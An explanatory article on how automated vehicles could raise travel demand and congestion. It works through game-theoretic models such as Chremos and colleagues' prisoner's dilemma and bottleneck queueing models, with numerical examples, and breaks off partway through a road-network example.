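# The social-mobility dilemma: how automated vehicles could raise travel demand, and why individual choices may be collectively costly

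## What automated vehicles change about the cost of a trip

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself for all or part of a trip. Unless qualified, the term here means a vehicle that needs no human driver where it operates. Manufacturers and governments promote AVs mainly for safety and convenience, and the convenience may change how much people travel. Car trips are less tiring when nobody has to drive, and people who cannot drive could travel by car alone. The social-mobility dilemma is the argument that each person gains by travelling more in this way, but people collectively end up worse off than if they had coordinated. "Mobility" here means travel, not movement between social classes.

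The name "social-mobility dilemma" comes from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Social Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles* by Chremos, Beaver and Malikopoulos (2019), engineers at the University of Delaware. (The better-known dilemma in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) concerns whom a car should protect in a crash.) In a social dilemma, each person does better by making a particular choice, but all do worse when everyone makes it. In Chremos and colleagues' version, the roads are a limited resource open to everyone, and each traveller either uses them in an automated car or goes by train, by bicycle or on foot.

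The dilemma rests on two claims. The first is that AVs raise vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the total distance that vehicles cover with or without people in them. The second is that the harm from this rise outweighs the benefit, yet no individual has reason to hold back. Chremos and colleagues derive this lack of individual incentive by treating the decision as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the equilibrium is an outcome where no one can gain by changing only their own choice. The first claim is a forecast about behaviour, and counts of miles can in principle settle it. The second also requires valuing the extra trips and the harm they do to other people, so someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, a region where elderly people visit their friends more often has more traffic but may still be better off.

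### The vehicles

Automation and connectivity are separate technologies. *A Review on Energy, Environmental, and Sustainability Implications* (Taiebat, Brown and colleagues, 2018) defines automation as any case in which a computer takes over control that a human driver normally exercises. A connected vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles or with the road. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) does both. The paper that named the dilemma is about CAVs, but most of its argument depends only on automation, since a commuter can sleep on the way to work whether or not the car is connected. Connectivity mainly affects how many cars fit on a road.

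SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks automation by how much a human must intervene or pay attention. Cruise control and lane-keeping rank low, and a driver who still has to watch the road gets only part of the relief from the effort of driving.

Ownership also matters. A private AV serves only the household that owns it, while a robotaxi belongs to a fleet that sells rides, such as Waymo's in several American cities. Much of the literature calls robotaxis "shared AVs" even when each ride carries one party. This can mislead, because serving customers one after another reduces the number of cars needed, but only putting strangers in the same ride reduces the miles needed to carry them.

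### The price of a trip in money and time

Transport economists treat a trip as something people pay for with money and with time. The value of travel time is the money a person would pay to spend one hour less travelling. The generalised cost of a trip combines the two:

generalised cost = money cost + (hours of travel × value of travel time)

Governments need a standard value of travel time to judge road and rail projects. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) sets it at $19.40 an hour for personal travel, including commuting, and at $38.80 for time spent walking, waiting or standing. The second figure is higher because people find that time more unpleasant. The values have risen a little since then, and a worked example in the department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 an hour for motorists'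 delay. An AV makes time in the car less unpleasant, which lowers the cost of each hour even though the trip takes as long as before, at least at first.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. A commuter travels 20 miles in 40 minutes, values travel time at $20 an hour and pays $0.30 a mile to run the car. The time costs $13.33 and the running costs are $6.00, so the generalised cost is $19.33. Now suppose that an AV lowers this commuter's value of travel time by 35%, to $13 an hour. The time costs $8.67 and the whole trip $14.67, a fall of 24%. Elasticity is the percentage change in travel that follows a one per cent change in its cost. With an elasticity of -0.5, travel rises by about 12%. (That is simple multiplication; a demand curve with the same elasticity at every point gives 15%.)

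The $0.30 figure is close to what people pay to drive one more mile. AAA, the American motoring association, put fuel and maintenance together at 24.03 cents a mile in *Your Driving Costs* (2025). *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?*, by Bradley and Myhre-Nunes, gives figures from AAA's 2026 study of 17.3 cents for fuel and 11.7 cents for maintenance, repairs and tyres, or 29 cents in all. The U.S. Department of Transportation also counts depreciation and arrives at $0.56. At that rate, the same commute costs $24.53 without automation, and the AV lowers the cost by 19%.

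The 35% cut is somewhat high by one early estimate. In a review of the research, *Travel Effects and Associated Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Automated Vehicles*, Rodier (2018) thought it reasonable that people in AVs would value time at 75% to 82% of a driver's value, a cut of 18% to 25%. In the example, that would mean 6% to 9% more travel.

The elasticity is the least certain of the three numbers, because it has to describe how people respond to a less tiring hour, and most of the evidence concerns how they respond to the price of petrol. Rodier gives the elasticity of VMT with respect to that price as -0.03 to -0.10 in the short run and -0.13 to -0.30 in the long run. Fuel is only about 18% of the generalised cost in the example, so an elasticity of -0.5 for the whole cost corresponds to roughly -0.09 for fuel alone, which is near the strong end of the short-run range and weaker than the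 long-run one. If people respond to a dollar's worth of tedium as they do to a dollar's worth of petrol, which is a big assumption, then -0.5 is a cautious choice for the long run.

### How travel can change

In the example, automation changes the cost of a trip by making travel time less burdensome. This applies to private AVs, and to robotaxis for people who would otherwise have driven, since taxi passengers already have their hands free. *Socioeconomic Impact of Emerging Mobility Markets and Implementation Strategies* (2020) gives comfort and convenience as a key reason to expect people to use vehicles more often and less predictably. Monetary costs may also fall. Rodier mentions cheaper insurance and fuel, if automated driving proves safe enough, and taxis that no longer have to pay a driver. The review found only one estimate of how taxi trips respond to fares, an elasticity of -0.22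 from New York City.

AVs also bring in new travellers: children, people whose disabilities prevent them from driving, and people without a reliable car. Private AVs and robotaxis can both serve the first two groups. Only robotaxis help people who cannot afford a car, and only if fares are low. Most of the studies that Rodier reviewed estimated that these groups would increase VMT by 10% to 14%. These studies extrapolated from a 2009 household survey, however, and their results depend largely on how much they assumed the new travellers would travel.

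Empty miles are the miles a vehicle drives with no passenger, and they have no real counterpart in ordinary private driving. Transport researchers also call them deadheading or, for private cars, zero-occupancy travel. A robotaxi drives empty between customers, and a private AV might drive empty to avoid a parking charge or to fetch something for its owner. An owner would allow this because nobody is in the car, so the generalised cost includes no time, only the $0.30 a mile. The commuter in the example could send the car home after arriving at work and summon it in the evening, adding 40 empty miles at a cost of $12 a day. This would double the day's mileage from 40 to 80, and it would save money wherever parking costs more than $12. Rodier found that empty travel rises with the price of parking and with distance from the urban core, and falls where more people share rides or use transit.

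Some of the growth in vehicle travel comes from people switching to cars for trips they already make. Someone who takes an automated car instead of walking, cycling or riding the bus adds vehicle miles to the road, and the bus usually still runs. Privately owned automated cars and robotaxis can both cause this shift, but robotaxis make it easier because passengers don't have to own a car. Rodier found that the research confirmed the expected direction of the shift but was too poor in quality to establish its size.

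Over time, people may choose more distant destinations or move further out. At the example's speed of 30 miles an hour, the generalised cost of $19.33 that used to cover a 20-mile commute covers a little over 26 miles in the AV. A household could use the extra distance to get a larger house without raising the generalised cost of its commute. This applies mainly to private AVs, because a robotaxi fare normally rises with distance and would discourage a long daily commute. Robotaxis could still make distant suburbs more practical by taking people between home and a railway station.

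AVs could also increase road capacity, because computers react faster than people and the vehicles could follow each other more closely. Unlike the other channels, this one does not depend on any single traveller or on who owns the vehicles. Most studies in Rodier's review were simulations, and they suggested that a fully automated fleet could double or triple the capacity of existing roads. One project that combined field tests with simulation found gains of 5% to 89%, depending on how many of the vehicles were connected and automated. Extra capacity makes trips faster, which attracts more traffic. Rodier estimates that a 10% increase in capacity leads to 3% to 6% more driving at first and 6% to 10% more eventually, so at the upper end the roads become as full as they were before. Studies disagree on the net effect. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*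 (2025) cites some in which AVs smooth out stop-and-go traffic and ease congestion, and others in which they induce new travel and raise VMT.

Adding the estimates for the separate channels does not give the total. A commuter who moves further out because travel is less tiring may also have given up the train, and a sum of the two effects would count those miles twice.

### Rebound and benefit

Writers often call the growth in travel a rebound effect, meaning extra use that follows when a technology makes an activity cheaper or easier and that offsets part or all of the expected saving. The idea comes from energy economics, where the usual example is a more efficient car whose owner then drives it further. *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing* (2026) describes this direct rebound, in which people use more of the same service, as better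 documented than indirect kinds, such as spending the money saved on something else that uses energy. For road transport, *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) cites a long-run rebound of about 32%, meaning that extra driving uses up about a third of the saving. No estimate specific to AI exists yet for the sector. With AVs, the expected savings are in fuel, emissions and delay. Taiebat and colleagues expected AVs to help the environment through better driving and better use of roads, but expected changes in how people travel to offset some of that benefit.

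A rebound figure counts miles or energy but leaves out the benefit travellers get from the extra trips, which they would not make if they gained nothing. Economists estimate that benefit with the "rule of half". Someone who almost travelled at the old cost gains nearly the whole reduction, and someone who barely decides to travel at the new cost gains almost nothing, so the average gain per new trip is half the reduction. In a worked example from the U.S. Department of Transportation, an improvement cuts the generalised cost of a trip from $75 to $65, and ridership rises from 200,000 to 250,000. The existing riders gain $10 each, or $2 million in all, and the 50,000 additional riders gain an average of $5 each, or $250,000.

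Apply this to the commute. For every 100 trips that people made before, they now make about 112. The original 100 each gain $4.67, which comes to $467. The 12 new ones are worth $2.33 each on average, or $28. Against this stand the external costs, those that a traveller imposes on others and does not pay. For an ordinary passenger vehicle the U.S. Department of Transportation recommended values in 2024 of 12 cents a mile for congestion, 4.2 cents for crashes, 1.3 cents for air pollutants other than carbon dioxide and a tenth of a cent for noise. That makes about $3.52 for a 20-mile trip, or $42 for the 12 new trips. (The 2024 table also had 11.1 cents for carbon dioxide, which would raise the cost of each trip to about $5.74; the department withdrew its carbon values in May 2025.)

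On these numbers, the new commutes fit claim B, because they are worth $28 to the people who make them and cost everyone else $42, which no commuter has a reason to count. But the $467 gain on trips people were already making is far larger than either figure, so this calculation does not show that AVs leave people worse off overall. The calculation assumes a fixed cost per mile, although delay gets worse as roads fill. It also uses a national average for congestion, updated from a 1997 study, and a rush-hour mile in a large city probably costs others much more.

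Delay also costs some travellers more than others. The commuter in the AV, who values travel time at $13 an hour, could sit in traffic for another 21 minutes before the trip cost as much as it did before automation. A neighbour who still drives, or who rides a bus on the same road, still values that time at $20 an hour and would lose about $7 from the same delay.

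## The choice to travel by automated car as a prisoner's dilemma

AV owners have no reason to consider the $7 that the bus passenger loses to other people's traffic. Chremos and colleagues built a mathematical game, meaning a set of choices with payoffs, around costs of this kind. They argue that it has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

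With many players, the same structure is known as the "tragedy of the commons", after the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. In the travel version, the shared resource is the roads.

### The game

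There are n travellers who need to cross a city. Each chooses once between a CAV and a way of travelling that does not add to congestion, such as the train, a bicycle or walking. (People who choose the second are "abstainers" below.) Everyone gets a benefit c from making the trip. A CAV user gets d on top, for privacy, flexibility and convenience. Each CAV trip also does harm worth e, through congestion and pollution, and all n travellers bear it equally, including those on the train. If m people use CAVs, the payoffs are:

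abstainer = c − m × (e/n)

CAV user = c + d − m × (e/n)

Chremos and colleagues then set e equal to d + 1, and make c larger than e so that no payoff falls below zero.

Someone who moves from the train to a CAV gains d, but the additional CAV lowers that person's own payoff by e/n. The net gain, d − e/n, doesn't depend on how many other people use CAVs, so if d is larger than e/n, the CAV is the dominant choice. The only equilibrium is for everyone to use a CAV, and each person then gets c + d − e, which is c − 1. If everyone had taken the train, each would have got c.

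Take ten travellers, with c = 4, d = 2 and e = 3, so that each CAV trip costs every traveller 0.3.

| Abstainers | Each abstainer gets | Each CAV user gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | – | 40 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 39 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 37 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 31 |
| 0 | – | 3.0 | 30 |

Each person who switches to a CAV raises their own payoff by 1.7 and lowers the combined payoff of the other nine by 2.7, so the group's total payoff falls by 1 with every switch. The last person who hasn't switched has the lowest payoff of all, 1.3, and would get 3 by switching.

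Partial cooperation benefits those who abstain from CAVs only if enough people abstain. With six abstainers, each gets 2.8, less than the 3 everyone gets when all use CAVs. With seven, each gets 3.1. In general, abstainers are better off than under universal CAV use only when their share of the population exceeds d/e, which is two thirds here. The more attractive CAVs are relative to the harm they do, the closer this threshold is to the whole population.

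### Travellers who compare themselves with others

Chremos and colleagues study two ways out of the dilemma. One uses a model by the economists Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people give some weight to their own payoff and some to fairness, measured by how close their share of the total is to an equal share.

Suppose six of the ten travellers abstain. Each abstainer gets 2.8 out of 36, or 7.8%, which is 2.2 percentage points below an equal share. By moving to a CAV, an abstainer would get 4.5 out of 35, or 12.9%, which is 2.9 points above it. Someone who cares enough about equal shares would stay on the train. If only five abstain, each is 2.9 points below an equal share and would be only 2.4 points above it after switching, so even someone who cares about equal shares would switch. Chremos and colleagues prove that, in general, abstention can last only if more than half of the travellers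 abstain.

That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because travellers must also care a lot about equality. Suppose all ten abstain and one is tempted by the extra 1.7. Under Chremos and colleagues' illustrative formula, this person would resist only if they weighted equal shares about 1,600 times as heavily as their own payoff. The exact figure depends on the units, since a share is a fraction and a payoff is not. But it grows roughly with the square of the population, reaching about 16 million with 1,000 travellers. One person's share of a large total is tiny whether or not they abstain, so wanting an equal share gives them very little reason to do so.

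Universal CAV use, the bad outcome, also remains an equilibrium however much weight people give to fairness, because a lone abstainer would be worse off and further from an equal share. A group of abstainers can be stable without benefiting its members. The six in the example might keep abstaining even though each of them would do better if everybody used CAVs.

### A voluntary agreement to abstain

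The other way out of the dilemma is for travellers to bind themselves to cooperate. Okada (1993), in *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements*, modelled self-interested people who can create an agency to enforce cooperation, but only if they freely consent. Chremos and colleagues apply this to travel. Each traveller first decides whether to join the negotiations, without knowing what the others have decided. If enough people join, they can set up an agency that makes its members abstain from using CAVs. Anyone who stayed out can still use one.

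People would like the agency to exist but would also like to stay outside it. If seven of the ten travellers form one, the members get 3.1 each and the three outsiders get 5.1 each. Staying out destroys the agreement only if it needs every traveller, in which case everyone joins. Otherwise, in Okada's solution, each person joins with a probability that depends on the ratio between what members gain from the smallest workable group and what one member would gain by leaving it. In the example, this ratio is 0.1 to 1.7, or about 0.06. Okada's equation then gives each person about a 12% chance of joining, and the chance that at least seven of the ten join is about 1 in 38,000.

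In larger populations the prospects vanish. The smallest workable group is at most one person past the break-even point, and one person's abstention is worth only e/n to each member. As n grows, this gain shrinks towards zero, while the gain from breaking away approaches d. Chremos and colleagues calculated the probabilities for populations of different sizes:

| Travellers | Smallest workable group | Chance that each joins | Chance that a large enough group forms |
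|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 60.2% | 23.6% |
| 7 | 5 | 13.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 7 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 11 | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 34 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper describes d as about 2, but its ratios correspond to roughly 2.11, so the row for ten travellers differs from the example. The chance of joining varies unevenly with the number of travellers because the smallest workable group has to be a whole number. A group of five is well past break-even when there are six travellers but only just past it when there are seven, so with seven there is little to gain from joining.

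The game happens only once, even though people commute every day. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against anyone who defects. But Usui (2008), in *ロード・プライシング理論とゲーム理論* ("Road pricing theory and game theory"), points out that this works when there are few players and is difficult among a large number of road users. Chremos and colleagues similarly justify a single game by noting that travellers in a big city rarely meet the same people again.

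The result about institutions, however, applies only to an agency that travellers set up from nothing and that binds nobody without their agreement. A city or national government already exists and can charge motorists who never consented. The vanishing probabilities are therefore a reason to doubt that travellers will restrain themselves through a club or a pledge, but they have no bearing on whether a toll would work.

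### The condition on d and e

Everything above depends on e being larger than d. The dilemma exists only if

e/n < d < e

If d is smaller than e/n, even a selfish traveller takes the train. If d is larger than e, universal CAV use is the best outcome for the group, and selfish choices lead to it. For example, if c and d stay at 4 and 2 but e falls to 1.5, the CAV is still the dominant choice, and everyone gets 4.5 instead of the 4 they would get by abstaining. In a city of a million people, e/n is close to zero, so whether there is a dilemma depends only on whether d is smaller than e.

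Chremos and colleagues say that the simplification e = d + 1 loses no theoretical insight. That is true if e is larger than d, because we can then choose a unit of measurement that makes the difference 1. If e is smaller than d, no choice of unit will produce a dilemma. The simplification therefore assumes the conclusion, and the paper has no data on either number.

The size of the loss also depends on the payoffs assumed. Chremos and colleagues warn of "catastrophically sub-optimal performance" without regulation or incentives, but their game is built so that each person always loses exactly 1, while c can be any number above e. The loss is a quarter of the best payoff when c is 4 and 1% of it when c is 100.

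The 20-mile commute gives a rough idea of how large the gains and costs are. By the U.S. Department of Transportation's values, such a trip in an ordinary car costs other people about $3.52, not counting carbon. Commuters who already drove gain $4.67 a trip from automation and add no miles by switching, so they do little new harm. Commuters who switch from the train to an AV gain between nothing and $4.67, since anyone who would gain more would already have been driving. If their gains are spread evenly over that range, about three in four gain less than $3.52 and are in the dilemma, while the rest gain more than they cost everyone else.

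So d and e differ between people and between roads. If all travellers were identical, the best outcome would be for everyone or nobody to use CAVs, but with real travellers it is almost certainly for only some people to use them.

### What the game leaves out

**Human-driven cars.** Chremos and colleagues assume that every car is a CAV, so the only alternative is to stay off the road. For most commuters in car-dependent places, the realistic alternative is the car they drive now. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mode choice between autonomous vehicles and manually-driven vehicles*, set up a game with this alternative and found the opposite dilemma, in which too few people choose AVs. Fifteen people choose between driving themselves and taking a driverless taxi on a single road. The taxi costs more, but the researchers assume that AVs use the road more efficiently, so each one shortens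 everybody's journey. Each person bears a cost of 80 if all fifteen drive, compared with 27 if all take the taxi. When people act in their own interest, nine or ten take the taxi, although twelve would be best for the group. With ten taxis on the road, a driver who switches raises their own cost from 30 to 31 but lowers the group's total from 500 to 441.

Taking the AV is the cooperative choice in Zhang and colleagues' game but the selfish one in Chremos and colleagues' game. Both can be reasonable, because an AV that replaces a human-driven car may free up road space, while an AV that replaces a seat on a train takes up road space. Zhang and colleagues fix the number of people on the road at fifteen, so nobody can switch from a train to the road, and Chremos and colleagues leave out the human drivers whose cars AVs would replace. A forecast needs to include both the train passengers and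 the human drivers who would switch to AVs, and the relative sizes of the two groups.

In the Chremos game, a CAV harms a train passenger as much as it harms another CAV user. This fits air pollution fairly well but congestion less well, since a traffic jam does not delay a train. In *Car Versus Public Transportation?*, Van Vugt, Meertens and Van Lange (1995) treated commuting as a prisoner's dilemma when people think about the environment, and as a game of "Chicken" when they think about journey times. In Chicken, the best choice is the opposite of what most others are doing, so a commuter does best to drive when the roads are empty and take the train when they are full.

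The ten-person example changes considerably if CAVs delay only each other. Suppose each CAV lowers every CAV user's payoff by 0.3 and does not affect abstainers. People gain by switching until six use CAVs, when users get 4.2 each and abstainers get 4. A seventh user would get 3.9, so nobody else switches. The group as a whole would do best with three CAVs. With six, congestion uses up most of the gain from the technology, but nobody is worse off than if CAVs did not exist.

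Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2025), in *Congestion Pricing, Carpooling, and Commuter Welfare*, reach a similar conclusion from a standard model of commuters queueing at a bottleneck. Making time in traffic more comfortable, without new economic incentives, may bring "zero improvement in social welfare". This is a weaker claim than the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how much harm reaches people outside the cars through pollution, buses stuck in the same traffic, or cuts to transit services that lose passengers.

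**Delay that grows faster than traffic.** In the game, the tenth CAV does exactly as much harm as the first. On real roads a few extra cars make little difference until the road is nearly full. Chremos, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of an Atomic Mobility Game With Uncertainty Under Prospect Theory*, use a more realistic formula, from the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads:

travel time = free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (traffic/capacity)⁴)

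For a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road, one more car delays the other drivers by a total of about 45 seconds when the road is at half its capacity, 12 minutes when it is at capacity, and about an hour when it is 50% above capacity. At $20 an hour, these delays cost $0.25, $4 and $20. So e may be far below d on a country road at noon and well above it on a city motorway at eight in the morning, even for the same person in the same car.

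Delay depends on the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity, so if a fully automated fleet doubled the capacity of a full road and traffic stayed the same, the delay that one more car imposes would drop from 12 minutes to 45 seconds. Chremos and colleagues assume a fully automated fleet, where these gains should be largest, but no increase in capacity. Extra capacity attracts extra traffic, so the improvement would shrink over time, and nobody knows how large it would be at first. Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Control Framework for Socially-Optimal Emerging Mobility Systems*, cites estimates of automation's effect on transport efficiency that range from a 45% improvement to a 60% deterioration.

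**People who cannot drive.** In the game, everyone can take the train, cycle or walk, so everyone gets the basic benefit c without a CAV. Suppose that one of the ten travellers has a disability that rules out all of these. Abstaining now means staying at home with a payoff of 0. If all ten abstain, the total payoff is 36. If only this person uses a CAV, they get 5.7, the others get 3.7 each, and the total rises to 39. The private gain is c + d, or 6, twice the total harm of 3. A rule that kept everyone out of CAVs would harm this traveller far more than it helped the rest.

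The game has no price for a CAV trip separate from d. A charge on CAV users would reduce d, and if it matched the harm that each trip does to other people, only those whose gain exceeded that harm would still travel by CAV. This would deal with the differences between travellers better than universal abstention could. Fares alone do not guarantee this result, because an operator sets them for its own reasons. In *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025), putting more robotaxis on the road does not always reduce the total cost to society, even after counting the operator's profit, and regulated fares can help by discouraging overuse.

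### Whether travellers have these preferences

The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that each person would most like to drive while others leave their cars at home. Their second choice is for nobody to drive, their third is for everybody to drive, and their last is to be the only one who gives up the car. Joshi, Joshi and Lamb (2005), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma and City-Centre Traffic*, tested this by asking 551 car owners in Oxford to choose between three pairs of outcomes based on these four. Only 2% had the full set of preferences. The most common pattern, at 48%, was that of an "assurance game", in which people are willing to cooperate if others do too, and defect mainly because they don't trust others to cooperate. Chremos and colleagues cite this study as an example of the prisoner's dilemma applied to city traffic, but its result is evidence against that application.

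There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Car owners answering a questionnaire may describe themselves as more cooperative than they are when they have to commute in bad weather. They were also thinking about ordinary cars. Automation raises d, and someone who would give up a tiring drive if their neighbours did might not give up a ride in which they could sleep for an hour.

Still, Van Vugt and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment with 56 car commuters in Maastricht, who imagined a 40-kilometre commute by car or train. Some participants expected most other commuters to drive, and the rest expected most to take the train. People who had made cooperative choices in an earlier task leaned towards the train when they expected others to take it. More self-interested people leaned towards the train when they expected others to drive. Neither group behaved like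 the players in the Chremos game, whose choices don't depend on how many other people travel by car.

Scholars dispute the herders' story for related reasons. *Institutions Matter* argues that herders, unlike suspects in separate cells, can talk to each other and may agree on an arrangement that changes the payoffs. Defection would then not always be the dominant choice, and the pasture would be closer to an assurance game. This argument is more convincing for a village than for a city of a million commuters, who, much like the suspects, cannot all talk to each other.

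An assurance game has two stable outcomes, and people may stay in the good one once they believe others will, so a credible promise of a reliable bus service or a car-free centre might be enough to keep them there. In a prisoner's dilemma the incentive to defect never goes away, so the charge or rule has to be permanent. The fairness model of Chremos and colleagues falls between the two, because travellers who want equal shares strongly enough can also settle at either outcome.

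### Later models by the same researchers

The Delaware group has since relaxed several of the assumptions. In *Mobility Equity and Economic Sustainability Using Game Theory*, Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022) give each traveller a budget and assign people to cars, buses, trains and bicycles with limited capacity. They also require the system to keep travel accessible. This model includes the people the original game left out. Malikopoulos proposes a central planner who collects travel requests through a phone app and uses tolls, fares and subsidies to steer people towards an efficient mix of cars and transit.

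The model closest to the original is in *A traveler-centric mobility game* (2023), also by Chremos and Malikopoulos. Travellers choose a route, a type of transport and a transfer point, and they face waiting times and delays that rise in proportion to traffic. A pricing mechanism charges people for heavily used services and can pay them to use others. Chremos and Malikopoulos show that the game has an equilibrium and bound its "price of anarchy", which is the welfare of the best possible outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. As the number of travellers grows, the bound approaches 2, so even the worst equilibrium would deliver at least about half of the achievable welfare. They also show that some equilibria come close to the best outcome. These results are much more hopeful than the original paper's, but they depend on the transfer points' budgets staying fixed as the number of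 travellers rises, and on everyone having complete information, which the paper itself calls unrealistic.

None of this settles whether e is larger than d. The 2023 models take the amount of travel as fixed and distribute it over routes and types of transport, so they cannot show whether AVs would lead people to travel more often or farther. Nobody has fitted the payoffs to data on real travellers either. Chremos and colleagues wrote in the original paper that research had not yet adequately addressed how automation would affect people's tendency to travel, and Chremos and Malikopoulos repeated the point in 2023.

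## Models of congestion and of declining transit

In the Delaware game, Chremos and colleagues chose a number for the harm that each CAV trip does to other people. Traffic models instead derive this harm from the way vehicles slow each other down. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in 1920 that drivers bear the delay they meet but not the delay they add. He imagined two roads between the same places, one wide and rough, the other narrow and smooth. Drivers fill the narrow road until it is no better than the wide one, although moving a few of them to the wide road would speed up the rest and slow nobody down.

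Suppose a road into a city takes 10 minutes to drive when it is empty and one minute more for every 200 cars. If 6,000 people drive, each trip takes 40 minutes. One more car slows each of the others by 0.3 seconds, too little to notice, but these delays add up to 30 minutes. The new driver considers their own 40 minutes but not the 30 minutes they add for everyone else, which are the external cost of the trip.

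### Queueing at a bottleneck

The road in this example has no rush hour. The economist William Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model adds one by letting drivers choose when to travel. Everyone wants to reach work at the same time, but the road has a narrow point, such as a bridge, where only a limited number of cars can get through each hour. Most people therefore have to arrive early, arrive late or queue, and queues settle at lengths where nobody can gain by leaving at a different time.

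*Robot Cars and Dynamic Bottleneck Congestion* (Van den Berg and Verhoef, 2015) applies this model to AVs. In its American example, 9,000 commuters make a trip that takes 20 minutes without a queue, and the bottleneck passes 3,600 cars an hour. An hour of driving or queueing costs each commuter $18.82, an hour of being early about $11.50 and an hour of being late about $44.70. If everyone wants to arrive at nine, the rush lasts two and a half hours. The first commuter arrives at about 7:01 and the last at about 9:31, both without queueing, while those who arrive on time queue for 73 minutes. Every commuter loses $22.82 to some combination of queueing and arriving early or late. The 20-minute drive itself costs another $6.27, so every trip costs $29.09.

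Now suppose that everyone gets an AV, which lowers the value of travel time by 20%, and that the bottleneck's capacity stays the same. The first commuter still arrives two hours early and still loses $22.82. Nobody else can do better for long, because if arriving at nine became more attractive, more people would do it and the queue would grow. The wait for those arriving at nine therefore rises from 73 minutes to 91, which costs them as much as the shorter wait did before. Each commuter gains only $1.25, because the 20 minutes of uncongested driving are less costly in an AV.

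The first person to buy an AV does much better, because they can travel at the height of the rush, where the queue is longest, and mind the queue less than the people around them. By van den Berg and Verhoef's formulas, they gain $5.82 a trip. As more people buy AVs, they crowd into the same part of the rush and lengthen the queue there, so each owner's gain falls to $3.54 when half the commuters have one and to $1.25 when all do. People in ordinary cars travel at the edges of the rush and lose nothing. This resembles the version of the ten-person game in which CAVs delay only each other.

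The gain also has to cover the cost of the vehicle. Van den Berg and Verhoef assume that an AV costs $1.13 more per trip than an ordinary car, after fuel savings. Everyone would still buy one and end up 12 cents a trip better off. If only 51% bought one, the average gain across all commuters would be $1.20 a trip. In this case a monopolist would do better for society than a competitive market, because its higher price would limit sales to that 51%.

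Extra capacity works in the opposite direction, because it helps every driver, not just the one who buys the AV. Van den Berg and Verhoef assume for their main results that a fully automated fleet doubles the bottleneck's capacity, with half of the increase coming from the last tenth of cars to be automated. In the American example, everyone buys an AV and the cost of a trip, including the vehicle, falls by 40%, to $17.56. In a Dutch example with a lower value of travel time, only 65% of commuters buy one. At that share, the capacity available to AVs is only about a tenth higher, and total costs fall by 5%. A subsidy of €0.84 a trip would persuade everyone to buy one, and costs would fall by 34%. Without the subsidy there are too few AVs, as in Zhang and colleagues' game about driverless taxis.

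In the same model, the market can supply too many AVs or too few, depending mainly on how much they increase road capacity. Van den Berg and Verhoef find that it is best for everyone to have one if capacity can rise by more than about 14%. If it can rise by less than about 10%, and AVs make travel time noticeably less burdensome, a competitive market sells too many. The engineering studies they review estimate capacity gains of 1% to 414%. Estimates for AVs that don't communicate with each other are generally the lowest, at 1% to 4% in one study and 7% in another. Two of the studies found that capacity could fall while AVs are still a minority, in one case because of how mixed traffic behaves at intersections. The large gains therefore mostly require nearly all vehicles to be connected AVs, and the transition could take decades.

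The 40% saving is also optimistic because Van den Berg and Verhoef hold the number of drivers fixed, so nobody makes a new trip or gives up the train when driving gets cheaper. If Rodier's estimates of how much traffic new capacity attracts are right, extra drivers would eventually fill most or all of the added space.

A single lower value of travel time also doesn't reflect that people prefer to sleep and work at different times of day. Pudāne (2020), in *Departure time choice and bottleneck congestion with automated vehicles*, compared a "Home AV", fitted out for things people do at home, such as sleeping or eating breakfast, with a "Work AV", fitted out for work. In Pudāne's illustration, doing something in the car is worth 30% as much as doing it in the usual place. The longest queue is 43% longer than with ordinary cars if everyone has a Home AV, with most of the increase early in the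 rush, and 18% longer if everyone has a Work AV, with the increase later. The increase is smaller with Work AVs because work done before the official start is worth less in the model than time at home, so being able to work on the way is a weaker reason to sit in a queue.

Pudāne leaves capacity unchanged and reaches the same conclusion as van den Berg and Verhoef do for that case. The rush starts and ends when it did before, so queues get longer but commuters' congestion costs stay the same. The 30% figure is a guess, and Pudāne recommends surveys and experiments to replace it.

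### Several roads

In a network with more than one road, extra capacity can slow everybody down. Negar Mehr and Roberto Horowitz, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied networks in which AVs and human-driven cars share the roads and every driver takes the fastest route. They proved that replacing human-driven cars with AVs can increase total delay, even though the number of cars stays the same and AVs need less space. If all trips have the same origin and destination, total delay cannot rise this way when AVs increase the capacity of every road in the same proportion, but it can when the proportion varies from road to road.

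In a hypothetical network, 4,000 cars cross a city by either of two routes. Each route consists of a city street, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a stretch of ring road, which always takes 45 minutes. A short motorway joins the two city streets, so drivers can use both streets and avoid the ring road. The motorway takes one minute for every 50 cars on it. In equilibrium, 1,000 drivers use the motorway, and every trip takes 70 minutes.

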